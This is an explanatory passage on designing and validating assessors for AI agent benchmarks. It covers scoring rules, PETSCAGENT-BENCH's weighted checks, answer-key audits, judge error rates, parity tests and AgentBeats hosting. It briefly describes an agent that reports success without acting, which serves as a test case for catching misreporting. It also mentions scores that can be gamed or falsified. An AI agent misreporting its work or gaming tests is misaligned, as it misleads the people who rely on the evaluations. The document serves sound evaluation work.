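Final-state scoring compares the environment after the attempt with the state that the task's author specified. It accepts any route to the goal and ignores what the agent claims to have done. It suits bookings, refunds and changes to files, if the environment responds the same way every time. It misses the order of events and penalises good outcomes that the author didn't expect. Anthropic reports that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, marked an attempt by its Opus 4.5 model as a failure after the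 model found a loophole in an airline policy and got the customer a better result than the author had planned.

For software, the assessor can run tests on the code the agent produced. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked. Tests are easy to repeat, and their results are hard to dispute. But they cover only what their author thought to test, so a clumsy or insecure repair can pass.

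A reference answer works when the question has one correct reply, such as a label, a name or a number. Ni and colleagues could compare labels exactly. With free text, exact comparison would reject "eighty dollars" when the reference answer is "$80", so the BrowseComp-Plus assessor uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to judge the final answer.

A model judge can also score work against a list of criteria, without a reference answer. The sample debate in the AgentBeats tutorial has no correct outcome, so a model scores each side from 0 to 1 on emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. In the sample record, one side wins 3.6 to 3.5. Model judges can assess tone or the quality of an explanation, which code handles badly, but they cost more and may give different scores to the same work, so assessor builders must check them against human graders. PETSCAGENT-BENCH uses model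 judges only for checks that ordinary code can't easily do.

An assessor can combine any of these rules with checks on the trajectory, such as requiring the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns against requiring a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because an agent may take an unexpected but correct path. A sensible compromise is to require only the steps that the policy demands.

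### Combining several checks into one score

An author with several checks can require an attempt to pass all of them or can add up weighted scores. The original τ-bench multiplies two results, each 0 or 1, according to *Tau-Bench*, an article about the benchmark. One is for leaving the database in the right state and the other is for giving the customer the necessary information. An agent that makes the right booking but quotes the wrong price therefore scores 0 and fails.

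A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps a developer see progress on hard tasks, but it lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Anthropic mentions a hybrid in which some checks are compulsory and others contribute to a total. A platform can also keep the scores separate and choose one as the headline score, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documents for the Inspect framework.

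### Writing the record

Finally, the assessor writes the scores in a form that a program can read. For each problem, Ni and colleagues' assessor records the correct label, the agent's label, whether they match, the type of any error, and the time taken. It then adds overall figures. The per-problem entries let someone else recalculate the total or find which problems caused a low score.

A total can also mislead when the test itself breaks down. In the sample result from RDI Foundation's BrowseComp-Plus assessor, an agent answers 42 of 830 questions correctly, a pass rate of 5.06%. An agent that was unreachable throughout would score 0%, the same as one that answered every question wrong. So when nothing passes and one fault affects every question, the assessor adds the error message and the number of questions affected.

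Gao's records allow five verdicts: pass, fail, partial, unknown and invalid. The "unknown" verdict mattered in a test where an agent needed clarification from the requester, but the test system withheld the reply. A rule based only on the goal failed all six completed attempts. The full rules failed one and marked five as unknown, because without the reply, nobody could tell what the correct document would have been. The records also identify the versions of the agent, the task and the checking code, so a reader can tell whether an old result still applies.

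On AgentBeats, the assessor's author also writes the database query that turns the records into a leaderboard. The query can show only what the assessor saved, so if the assessor saves only a pass rate, the leaderboard can't break it down.

### When a fixed script is enough

Ni and colleagues' assessor is an ordinary script that needs no language model. It sends a problem, waits for the reply, extracts a label and compares it with the answer key. The script ran behind an A2A server and compared two very different agents on 203 problems. An agent that reasoned step by step in words got 73.9% right, while one that translated the problems into formal logic and ran a solver got 86.7%.

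Other assessors need tools but still follow a fixed order. PETSCAGENT-BENCH's assessor calls a compiler to check whether a program compiles, then runs the result. Its stages always come in the same order, and a language model contributes to only some of the scores, although its developers call it an autonomous agent.

An assessor has to choose its own actions when its author can't predict where the evidence will be. For example, if the task is to build a small web application, one assessee may put the login code in a single file and another may spread it over ten, so the assessor has to explore the project to find out whether logging in works. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and Ashley) tested such an assessor on DevAI, a set of software-development tasks with 365 requirements. The assessor did much better than a language model judging without an agent's abilities and was as reliable as the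 human baseline.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says agent judges do better because a judge that reads everything once reasons shallowly and can't check its conclusions against the real system. *AJ-Bench* (2026) also found that judges with tools did better than judges without them, but for budget reasons it tested only two models with tools, compared with more than a dozen without.

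That cost is one reason to prefer a script whenever the author can list the necessary checks before the run. Another is that a freely exploring judge may inspect different files each time and reach a different verdict. The airline task doesn't need such a judge because its author can list every check in advance.

### PETSCAGENT-BENCH: fourteen checks on one program

PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving large numerical problems, often on many processors. A team at Argonne National Laboratory built PETSCAGENT-BENCH to test whether agents can use PETSc properly. Its three components are the assessor, the assessee, and an MCP server that compiles and runs programs for the assessor. Each of its six problems is a file with a description, test cases and reference outputs.

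The assessor begins with four gates, which are pass-or-fail checks. The program must compile, run to the end, use memory safely, and follow basic PETSc rules such as starting and shutting down the library correctly. A program that fails any gate scores zero, and its assessment stops. This order saves money because the model judge never evaluates code that doesn't run.

Two metrics come next. The accuracy score depends on the relative error ε, which is the size of the difference between the program's output and the reference, divided by the size of the reference:

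accuracy = min(1, e^(−ε/τ))

The tolerance τ is one part in a million unless the author changes it. An error equal to the tolerance scores 0.37, and an error ten times as large scores 0.00005. The formula therefore gives partial credit only within a narrow range of errors, and nearly full or nearly zero credit outside it. The other metric is running time. A program scores 1.0 if it finishes within a second, 0.8 at 5 seconds, 0.6 at 15 and 0.2 at 60. Times between these points get intermediate scores, and the score keeps falling after a minute.

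Eight quality checks complete the assessment. Two use ordinary code, and six use a language model, sometimes with help from code. Every check has a confidence between 0 and 1 that sets its weight within its category. The author fixes the confidence for code checks, while the model judge reports its own. A wrong judgment reported with high confidence therefore counts more than a judgment reported with low confidence.

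The table lists all fourteen checks, with scores for an invented program that passes every gate, runs in 5 seconds and has an error of half the tolerance. The confidences for the model-judged checks are invented too.

| Check | Stage | Category | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Gate | Correctness | 1.0 | 1 |
| Execution | Gate | Correctness | 1.0 | 1 |
| Memory safety | Gate | Correctness | 0.7 | 1 |
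| Use of PETSc's interface | Gate | Library-specific | 1.0 | 1 |
| Numerical accuracy | Metric | Correctness | 1.0 | 0.607 |
| Running time | Metric | Performance | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Readability | Quality | Code | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Style | Quality | Code | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Documentation | Quality | Code | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Choice of algorithm | Quality | Appropriateness | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Choice of solver | Quality | Appropriateness | 0.6 | 0.70 |
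| Best practices | Quality | Library-specific | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Error handling | Quality | Library-specific | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Parallel awareness | Quality | Library-specific | 0.8 | 0.50 |

### From fourteen scores to one

The assessor computes each category score as the average of its check scores, weighted by confidence. For appropriateness, this gives (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.70) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.76, or 76 out of 100. The composite score is the weighted sum of the five category scores.

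The published formula includes every check in a category, so the three passed gates under correctness count towards its score, which is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.607) / 3.7 = 0.89. If passing a gate only let the program continue to the later stages, the correctness score would be the accuracy score alone, 0.61. The next table shows both calculations.

| | Weight | Passed gates count | Passed gates left out |
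|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.35 | 89 | 61 |
| Performance | 0.15 | 80 | 80 |
| Code | 0.15 | 80 | 80 |
| Library-specific | 0.20 | 58 | 42 |
| Appropriateness | 0.15 | 76 | 76 |
| **Composite** | | **78** | **65** |
| **Composite if accuracy is zero** | | **73** | **44** |

Now suppose that the program's numbers are completely wrong and everything else stays the same. If passed gates count, the composite falls by less than six points, from 78 to 73. In PETSc's code repository, which uses slightly different weights, the silver tier starts at 70 points and is meant for good code with minor issues. The program would therefore stay silver even though its results are useless. If passed gates are left out, the same fault lowers the composite by 21 points, and the program drops from bronze to fail.

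The results in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* don't fit its printed formula. The formula counts passed gates, so any program that passed them would score at least 2.7 / 3.7, or 73, for correctness. Yet the models' average correctness on such programs ranges from 33 to 76. The team probably left passed gates out of the calculation. If so, wrong numbers can lower a program's score by up to 35 points, but the program can still get about 50 from the other four categories.

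### How three models scored

The team tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, giving each agent three attempts at each of the six problems. The average composite scores were 39.0 for Claude, 38.9 for Gemini and 32.6 for GPT-5.2. Of the 54 attempts, 25 scored zero because they failed a gate, and 13 scored above 80. An earlier version of the paper reported 46.4 for Gemini and 42.4 for Claude, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better.

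Every program that failed the gates either did not compile or crashed. No model's program for the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, passed the gates. Anthropic advises authors to suspect a flaw in the task when frontier models never pass it. Nine attempts are too few to apply that advice, and the team's reference outputs come from hand-written PETSc programs, which is good evidence that the problem can be solved.

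Programs that passed the gates were usually readable and fast. They scored lowest in the library-specific category, where no model averaged more than 67. In 20 of 29 cases, the error-handling score was exactly 0.30, mostly because the programs didn't use PETSc's current method of catching errors. A test that checked only the output would have missed this. The models seem to have learned an older method from their training data, so giving them up-to-date documentation might help.

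Claude and Gemini tied on the composite score, but Claude got 12 of its 18 programs through the gates and Gemini only 9. Since failed programs score zero, Claude's successful programs must have averaged about 58 points and Gemini's about 78. A developer would try to improve the quality of Claude's programs but would first try to get more of Gemini's to compile. A leaderboard should show the gate pass rate and the category scores beside the composite, because readers can't see these differences from the composite alone.

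Even with separate scores, a badly wrong program can rank above a slightly untidy correct one. An author can prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy that every program must reach. Partial credit is easier to defend in the Argonne team's benchmark, because the team describes it as a diagnostic tool and warns against treating a score as proof that code is safe to use. An airline choosing an agent to charge customers' cards would be safer multiplying the scores, as τ-bench does.

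## Checking that the assessor scores correctly

An assessor can run without an error message and still give wrong scores. The answer key may contain mistakes, the scoring code may accept an empty reply, a model judge may be too lenient, and a converted benchmark may differ from the original. The benchmark author can test for all these faults before ranking any agent. The answer key comes first because the later checks rely on it.

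### Checking the answer key

The logic problems in Ni and colleagues' assessor come from FOLIO, a dataset based on situations described in Wikipedia. FOLIO gives each problem in both English and formal logic. Ni and colleagues checked the labels with a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements.

The prover first confirms that the premises can all be true together, because contradictory premises would make any conclusion both true and false. It then adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises. If that produces a contradiction, the conclusion must be true. For example, if the premises are "every pilot has a licence" and "Mira is a pilot", adding "Mira has no licence" produces a contradiction, so "Mira has a licence" is true. If adding the conclusion itself to the premises produces a contradiction, the conclusion is false. If neither addition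 produces a contradiction, the conclusion is uncertain.

When the prover's result didn't match the label, one language model looked for mistakes in the formal translation, such as unbalanced brackets or inconsistent names, and another corrected them. The models repeated this until the result matched or they reached a limit on rounds. Of the 203 problems in the validation set, which the team used to test agents, 154 matched immediately and 10 matched after repair. The other 39, or 19.2%, remained unresolved.

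This procedure finds bad translations more reliably than bad labels. It edits the formula until the prover's result matches the label, so a wrong label could go undetected if the model changed the formula to fit it. Only 10 validation problems passed this way, so the effect on the scores must be small. The 39 unresolved problems matter more because the team left them in the test.

### How far 39 unresolved problems could move the scores

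The agent that reasoned in words answered 150 of the 203 problems correctly, and the agent that used a logic solver answered 176. Ni and colleagues don't give separate results for the 39 unresolved problems, so a reader can only calculate upper and lower bounds on those results.

The lowest possible score assumes that an agent's answers matched the key on all 39 and that the key was wrong every time. The first agent would then have 150 − 39 = 111 correct answers. The highest possible score assumes that the key wrongly rejected as many of the agent's answers as possible. The first agent had 53 answers marked wrong, so it could gain all 39. The solver agent had only 27 marked wrong, so it could gain at most 27.

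| Agent | Published score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in words | 73.9% (150) | 54.7% (111) | 93.1% (189) |
| Uses a logic solver | 86.7% (176) | 67.5% (137) | 100% (203) |

The ranges overlap, so the unresolved problems could in principle reverse the ranking. The solver agent leads by 26 problems. If a correct label turns out to favour the other agent's answer over the solver's, the lead shrinks by two, so 14 such problems would put the other agent ahead.

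Label errors are unlikely to explain the solver agent's whole lead. A problem may be unresolved because its formal translation is faulty, even if its label is correct, and Ni and colleagues estimate that 1.5% of the validation set, or about three problems, may be mislabeled. Three wrong labels could reduce the lead by at most six problems, from 12.8 percentage points to 9.9. The solver agent is therefore probably better on this test, but the size of its lead is less certain than the published scores suggest.

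Separate results for the 39 problems would make the ranges much narrower. Gao gives a formula for a set of N attempts with n₊ passes and n? unresolved results:

n₊ / N ≤ pass rate ≤ (n₊ + n?) / N

For FOLIO, n₊ would be the number of correct answers among the 164 confirmed problems, and each agent's range would be 19.2 points wide (39 / 203). The ranges in the table are 38 and 33 points wide. In Gao's own main tests, 23 of 30 completed attempts passed and five were unresolved, so the range is 77% to 93%. The range doesn't allow for chance, so the result of a repeat test could fall outside it.

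If the team can check only some labels by hand, it should start with the unresolved problems labelled "false". The solver agent got 47 of the 61 "false" problems right and the other agent got 27. That difference of 20 makes up most of the solver agent's overall lead of 26 problems.

### Defects in tasks with automated tests

When a benchmark scores work by running tests, a bad test distorts the scores just as a wrong label does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a model judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too restrictive, some tests checked too little, and some environments had changed since release because they depended on outside software.

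The team repaired the tasks and released them as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which agent is best, but a buyer who needs an agent to pass, say, 70% of tasks could have rejected a suitable one because of the defects.

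Changes in outside software can also break a task that worked when it was released, so an author needs to repeat the checks throughout the life of the benchmark.

### Running agents whose score is known in advance

The next check tests the assessor itself. The author writes simple agents that behave in a fixed way, decides what score each deserves, and compares it with the score the assessor gives.

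Every CUBE package includes a scripted agent that runs a practice task from start to finish. Lacoste and colleagues expect this run to earn a reward of exactly 1.0, and developers can repeat the test automatically after every code change. A lower reward means that something in the environment, the tools or the scoring has broken.

A scoring rule that gave every attempt full marks would also pass this test. The author therefore needs a second agent that does nothing, which should score zero. For the airline task, a few more scripts would test individual parts of the scoring rule.

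| Scripted agent | Correct verdict | Fault revealed by any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gets consent and books the flight that costs $80 more | Pass | The task is impossible or the scoring is broken |
| Does the same, but searches for flights before asking for the booking code | Pass | The assessor demands one particular route |
| Never replies | Fail | The assessor rewards an empty attempt |
| Reports success without changing the booking | Fail | The assessor trusts the agent's report |
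| Books the right flight but charges the card twice | Fail | The assessor doesn't check for side effects |
| Charges the card before getting consent | Fail | The assessor ignores the order of events |

An agent that does nothing can sometimes pass a task. Suppose a customer asks an airline for a refund that its policy forbids. The database should stay unchanged, so if the assessor checks only its final state, an agent that never replies will pass. If 10 of 50 tasks were like this, an agent that did nothing would score 20%. The task's author can fix this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that the refund isn't allowed.

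On tests with a short list of possible answers, the equivalent is an agent that always gives the same answer. In the FOLIO test, 73 of the 203 problems have the label "true", so an agent that always answered "true" would score 36%. This score is a better baseline than zero for judging the two agents' scores.

Gao similarly tested the checking code before using it on real agents, with cases that included correct work, known violations, missing evidence and records with forged identities. A separately written checker, without access to the first checker's verdicts, then gave the same verdicts on all 30 completed attempts. This mainly rules out coding errors, because both programs could make the same mistake if they followed the same flawed specification.

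CUBE has a separate set of stress tests for whether the environment can handle many attempts at once, which scripted agents don't test. These tests check that resetting a task repeatedly gives the same starting state, that simultaneous attempts don't affect each other, and that the benchmark stays within its declared limits on memory and other resources. A benchmark that passes gets a badge in CUBE's public registry.

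### Measuring a model judge against people

Scripted agents can show that a model judge scores obvious cases correctly. But real attempts are often partly right or right in an unexpected way, so the evaluation's author also has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who have examined the same work.

Zhuge and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with DevAI. Three coding agents attempted its 55 tasks. Human experts, a plain language model and an agent judge then each decided which requirements the results met. The human evaluation took 86.5 hours. The agent judge matched the human baseline in about two hours, for $31. The study used models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence of how accurate a current judge is.

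A November 2026 survey, also titled *Agent-as-a-Judge*, counts a judge as an agent only if at least one of its steps gathers evidence, verifies a particular point, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check. Asking a model for an overall score several times doesn't qualify. An agent judge can therefore go wrong by choosing the wrong check, misreading the result, or drawing the wrong conclusion from several correct results. Reviewers should note which of these errors occurred, because each needs a different fix.

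The comparison with people should produce two error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of bad work that the judge accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of good work that it rejects. Many studies report other measures. *AJ-Bench* mainly uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) with recall (the share of good work that it passes). A judge with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, as does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first judge rejects 40% of the good work, while 40% of the work that the second passes is bad.

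*An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate the false-pass and false-fail rates of an agent that inspects replication packages, the code and data that researchers publish so that others can repeat their work. The agent agreed with human reviewers on 75.4% of criteria. When it passed a criterion, it was right 86.4% of the time. It passed 81.5% of the criteria that the reviewers had passed, so its false-fail rate was 18.5%.

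The three percentages determine the false-pass rate if every criterion has only two possible verdicts. Out of 1,000 criteria, the reviewers would pass about 785 and fail about 215, and the agent would wrongly pass about 101 of those 215, a false-pass rate of 47%. Precision is still 86.4% because the reviewers passed most of the criteria. If the agent could also give a third verdict, such as "unclear", the false-pass rate would be lower.

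### What judge errors do to a comparison

Judge errors can hide real differences between agents. If an agent truly passes a share p of its tasks, the judge will report:

reported pass rate = p × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − p) × false-pass rate

If two agents have true pass rates of 60% and 40%, a judge with the error rates from the replication study (failing 18.5% of successful runs and passing 47% of failed ones) would report about 68% and 61%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 7, which chance could easily hide when there are few tasks.

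This calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both agents. A judge that is more lenient towards confident, well-written reports could rank the worse agent first. The author should therefore have people check attempts by several agents and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each agent.

The sample also needs enough failed attempts. If people identify 100 failed attempts and the judge passes 10 of them, the 95% margin of error on the false-pass rate is about six percentage points. A random sample from a strong agent may contain very few failures, so the author may have to collect more.

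Agreement between two model judges can't replace this work. PETSCAGENT-BENCH's two judges gave similar scores, but two models can make the same mistake. Lacoste and colleagues warn that model judges often misidentify why an agent failed, so a developer who relies on a judge's explanation may fix the wrong fault.

### Judging work that is hard to verify

Model judges do worse when no test or document can settle the question. In the replication study, the agent agreed with people on 84.6% of criteria about code and computing environments, but on only 38.0% of criteria about experimental rigour. The agent can check that an installation file exists by looking for it, but it has to weigh an experiment's whole design to decide whether the experiment supports its conclusion.

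Research proposals are harder still, because nobody has run the experiments yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77%.

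Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the model can judge proposals at all.

The human figure also has limits. Researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels given with strong confidence. Both steps make the answer key more trustworthy, but they probably leave out the closest decisions, where experts would agree less often. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The key also records which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody yet knows which would have led to better research.

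These results suggest that an assessor for research plans or long reports should check facts with code or a tested model judge, and have several human experts judge overall quality. If the experts agree with each other only 77% of the time, the assessor's author should also publish that figure, because small differences in score will then mean little.

### Comparing simulated users with real ones

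A simulated user can break its instructions, for instance by revealing the booking code too early. Sierra's audit found errors of this kind, with simulated users ending conversations early. A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer, perhaps by being more patient or giving clearer answers. Detecting that difference requires a comparison with real people.

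In Gao's clarification test, seven of eight attempts produced the right document when the requester's reply was available, compared with none of the six completed attempts when the test system withheld it. A capable agent could fail in the same way if a simulated user left the conversation before answering, and the low score would wrongly suggest that the agent was at fault.

Gao avoided simulated users by having a program give a fixed reply for each task and request. This removes one source of error, but the test doesn't measure how an agent copes with a vague or impatient customer.

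To test a simulated user directly, the author could recruit people, give them the same brief as the model, and have them talk to the same agent. The pass rates with people and with the simulated user should be close. The author should also compare how often each kind of user gives information without being asked, changes their mind or gives up, because two differences can cancel out. For example, a simulated user that is unusually clear but quits early might produce a realistic pass rate even though it doesn't behave like a person.

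Such a study is expensive. If the pass rate is around 60%, the author needs about 375 conversations with people and 375 with the simulated user to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. A smaller study could still reveal obvious faults, such as a simulated user that never makes a spelling mistake or misunderstands a question.

### Testing a converted benchmark against the original

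Many assessors are converted from older benchmarks, and the conversion can accidentally change the scores, for example through a different time limit, a missing file or a reworded instruction. *AI Agents That Matter* found in 2024 that when agent developers rewrote evaluation scripts, they introduced inconsistencies that readers could mistake for progress in agent design.

Harbor uses parity experiments to check whether converting a benchmark changes its scores. The person converting the benchmark runs the same agent on the original and converted versions and compares the scores. The model, harness and limits must be the same for both versions, or the comparison can't separate the effects of the conversion from those of the settings.

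The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, used Harbor in this way for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the team fixed several problems in the framework and then tried to reproduce OpenAI's published results. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex than in a harness with only a terminal, so comparing scores from different harnesses could have made a good conversion look faulty.

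Similar totals can hide differences on individual tasks. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks in both the original and the conversion, but 10 of its passes in each version are tasks it failed in the other. The totals match, but 20 tasks had different results. Some of this is chance, because an agent rarely repeats itself exactly. To find out how much, the tester can run the original twice and count how many results change. If far more results change between the original and the conversion, the conversion probably caused the extra changes.

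When both versions accept the same kind of output, the tester can save the agent's work once and score it with each version's code. Any difference in the results must then come from the scoring. This method won't detect a changed instruction or environment, so the tester still needs some complete runs.

### The AgentBeats coding case study

Liu and colleagues checked whether AAA reproduces published results by running coding agents through AgentBeats and comparing the scores with those already public. They conclude that agentified evaluation "preserves fidelity with the public record". Wizwand, an index of machine-learning papers, links their paper to SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DevEval, another coding benchmark.

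The study also produced comparisons that were not publicly available before. Developers usually publish results for their own agents on benchmarks they choose, so two products may never have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. With a common interface, a tester can run every agent on every benchmark and make the missing comparisons.

Trust in the new results depends on the fidelity check, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. If AgentBeats reproduces the known scores for an agent and a benchmark, a reader has some reason to trust a new score for that agent on another benchmark. That reason is weaker for an agent with an unusual design, since its A2A wrapper could introduce a fault that none of the known cases would reveal.

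The case study is good evidence that moving a coding benchmark to A2A can leave its scores undistorted. But it covers only coding, where the assessor can usually run tests on finished code. An airline assessor with a simulated customer has more parts that could change during conversion, so it needs its own parity experiment.

### Why a matching score can still be wrong

A parity experiment uses the old benchmark as its standard, so it can't detect that benchmark's mistakes. A faithful conversion of Terminal-Bench 2.0 would reproduce all 28 defective tasks. Repairing them during the conversion could raise scores by as much as 12 points, and the repaired version would fail the parity test.

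SWE-Bench Pro has a similar problem. An audit published in May 2026 by the company Datacurve found that the benchmark graded about a third of attempts incorrectly, according to Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026). CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was within three points of OpenAI's, which is evidence that their set-ups were similar but not that either score accurately measured the model's ability to repair software.

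The author should convert the benchmark and repair it in separate steps. The first step is to convert it without changing the tasks and confirm that the scores match. Any repairs can then go into a new numbered version, and the author can run the same agents on both versions to show how much the repairs changed the scores. Benchmark maintainers already publish numbered revisions. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating scoring programs, cites release notes for τ-bench 1.0.0 from March 2026 and SWE-bench Pro V2 from September. The author should state which version a parity result matched, because a conversion that was faithful in August may reproduce scores that the maintainers have since replaced.

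## Hosting and running an assessment

The machine that runs an assessment and the people who control that machine affect the scores and how far a reader can trust them. AgentBeats uses GitHub to run its assessments. GitHub is a service that stores code and can run programs on its own machines.

### From container image to leaderboard

Suppose the airline wants to enter its customer-service agent on AgentBeats. It first packages the agent as a container image, a file from which any suitable machine can start an identical copy. AgentBeats requires the image to be built for the type of processor in GitHub's machines and published in GitHub's registry. The assessor's author packages the assessor in the same way. Each then registers their image on the AgentBeats site and receives an identifier for their agent.

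The author also creates a leaderboard repository, a public collection of files on GitHub that holds the results and the workflow for running the test. The author links the repository to the assessor's page and sets up a webhook, an automatic message that alerts AgentBeats when new results arrive.

To enter, the company makes its own copy of the repository (a "fork" on GitHub) and fills in a short file named scenario.toml. In the AgentBeats template, this file contains the assessor's and assessee's identifiers and settings such as the domain ("airline") and the number of tasks (three). The company stores the keys for its commercial models separately as GitHub secrets, which the workflow passes to the agents when it starts them.

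The company can try the assessment on its own computer first. When the company uploads the finished file to its fork, GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running programs, starts the agents and the test. The assessor returns the scores as an A2A artifact, which the workflow converts into a JSON results file. The company then clicks a link to create a pull request, a proposal to add the file to the author's repository. If the author merges it, the webhook alerts AgentBeats, which updates the leaderboard.

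Authors can vary the procedure. In Froot-NetSys' *NetArena Agentbeats Leaderboard*, the repository for an assessor that tests agents on computer-network problems, the workflow opens the pull request automatically. When submitters have to click a link to open it instead, they can see the score before deciding whether to submit it.

### Who controls each step

| Step | Who controls it | What others have to trust |
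|---|---|---|
| Building the assessee | Submitter | The image contains the agent that the submitter names |
| Building the assessor | Assessor's author | It scores fairly and doesn't misuse the submitter's model key |
| Editing the scenario and workflow | Submitter, in the fork | The run used the official workflow and permitted settings |
| Providing the machine | GitHub | Each run starts clean, with the expected resources |
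| Submitting the result | Submitter | The submitter didn't discard worse runs |
| Merging the result | Assessor's author | The author treats every entry alike |
| Updating the leaderboard | AgentBeats, using the author's query | The table includes every merged result that qualifies |

A badly written assessor could run up a large bill for the submitter. The template gives an OpenAI key to the assessor as well as the assessee, because the airline assessor makes paid calls to simulate its customer. When the company runs the test in its own fork, both keys belong to the company. AgentBeats advises developers to set a spending limit, and suggests $10 with an alert at $5 for a key that serves a single agent. The company could also create a key for this one test and cancel it afterwards.

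The owner of a fork can edit any file in it, including the workflow and the results, so a run on GitHub's machines doesn't prove that a score came from the official assessor. AgentBeats relies on the assessor's author to check entries before merging them. A careful author would compare the submitted workflow with the original and rerun a sample of the tasks, but rerunning them costs money and requires access to the same agent. If the author has also entered an agent, someone else should review the rival entries because the author has a conflict of interest.

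The sample scenario.toml identifies the agents and the test settings but doesn't specify memory or processor limits, although the tutorial says the file "fully describes the assessment". A model provider can also update the model that an agent calls. Someone who runs the same file six months later may therefore get a different score for reasons other than chance.

### Keeping an agent, its tasks or its data private

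A public workflow won't suit a company that wants to keep its agent secret or a benchmark author who wants to keep the tasks secret. Liu and colleagues identify five operation modes for AgentBeats, designed to make standardised assessment workable under constraints on openness, privacy and reproducibility. Other benchmarks had to make the same compromises, and their rules show what outsiders lose with each kind of secrecy.

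*AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, classifies agents by how much others can reproduce. If an agent's code and model weights are both public, anyone can repeat the whole run, but if only the code is public, others can reproduce just part of it. If both are secret but programs can call the agent over a network, outsiders can verify the result without learning the method. This last arrangement would suit the airline company, and it fits A2A, which already hides an agent's workings. Outsiders can verify the result only while the company keeps the same version of the agent online.

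Hiding the tasks makes more sense for a competition or for tests that contain confidential material. Participants in *AssetOpsBench-Live*, a platform for testing agents on industrial operations, submit their code in a container, and the platform runs it on hidden tasks. They receive scores and a summary of common failures, such as repeating a step, but no trajectories. They can improve their agents without seeing the industrial data, but they cannot investigate a score they think is wrong, and nobody can repeat the test without the organiser's help.

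*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes a benchmark covering 41 kinds of electrical-engineering task. A public program creates hidden versions of public tasks by changing their numbers, using a private seed (a starting value for its random numbers). Anyone can inspect the program or make a similar set with another seed, but only the operator knows the tasks in the official test. The operator publishes only overall results, because an agent's answer to a hidden task could reveal the solution. After a round ends, the operator could release its seed so that others could repeat the test exactly.

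A buyer may want to keep the whole test private. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), which covers the defence of company computer systems, lets an organisation use the public test's harness and criteria with its own data and expected answers. The organisation can run the model judges on its own machines, so confidential data never leaves them. The benchmark excludes private results from public comparisons. The airline could use a similar arrangement to test agents on its real bookings before buying one.

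A platform can also publish scores it hasn't checked. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, for a series of reasoning puzzles, accepts self-reported scores on public tasks and encourages readers to validate them. ARC Prize runs the tests itself only for the semi-private sets of its first two benchmarks. The public AgentBeats workflow falls between these two approaches, since the submitter starts the run but the assessor's author can inspect the files before accepting the score.

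### The AgentBeats competition

The largest trial of the workflow so far was a competition hosted by Berkeley RDI, the university centre behind AgentBeats. The competition offered more than $1 million in prizes and resources, according to its launch notice, *Announcing*. In the first phase, which closed to entries in January 2026, teams built assessors. In the second, teams built assessees and tested them on assessors the organisers had selected.

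More than 1,300 teams had joined the competition by 18 February, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Liu and colleagues count 298 assessors and 467 assessees over its five months, so many teams probably never finished an agent, though some may have worked together.

The second phase began on 23 February with three planned sprints, each covering a few subjects such as finance or cybersecurity. The organisers later added a fourth for general-purpose agents, and Berkeley RDI extended its deadline from 24 May to 2 June. To qualify, a team had to run its agent on at least five assessors from at least three categories. Berkeley RDI told entrants that a strong agent would keep the same architecture across very different tasks, without special code or stored answers for particular benchmarks. The judges also considered cost.

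This rule tested whether one agent could enter many assessments. The total of 467 assessees doesn't show whether one could, but the third sprint's results give partial evidence. Berkeley RDI lists a team called AgentWhetters first on SWE-bench Pro and second on CyberGym, and a team called Pegasus first on CyberGym and joint first on Pi-Bench, a safety test. Each team entered two kinds of test, but it may have used a different agent for each.

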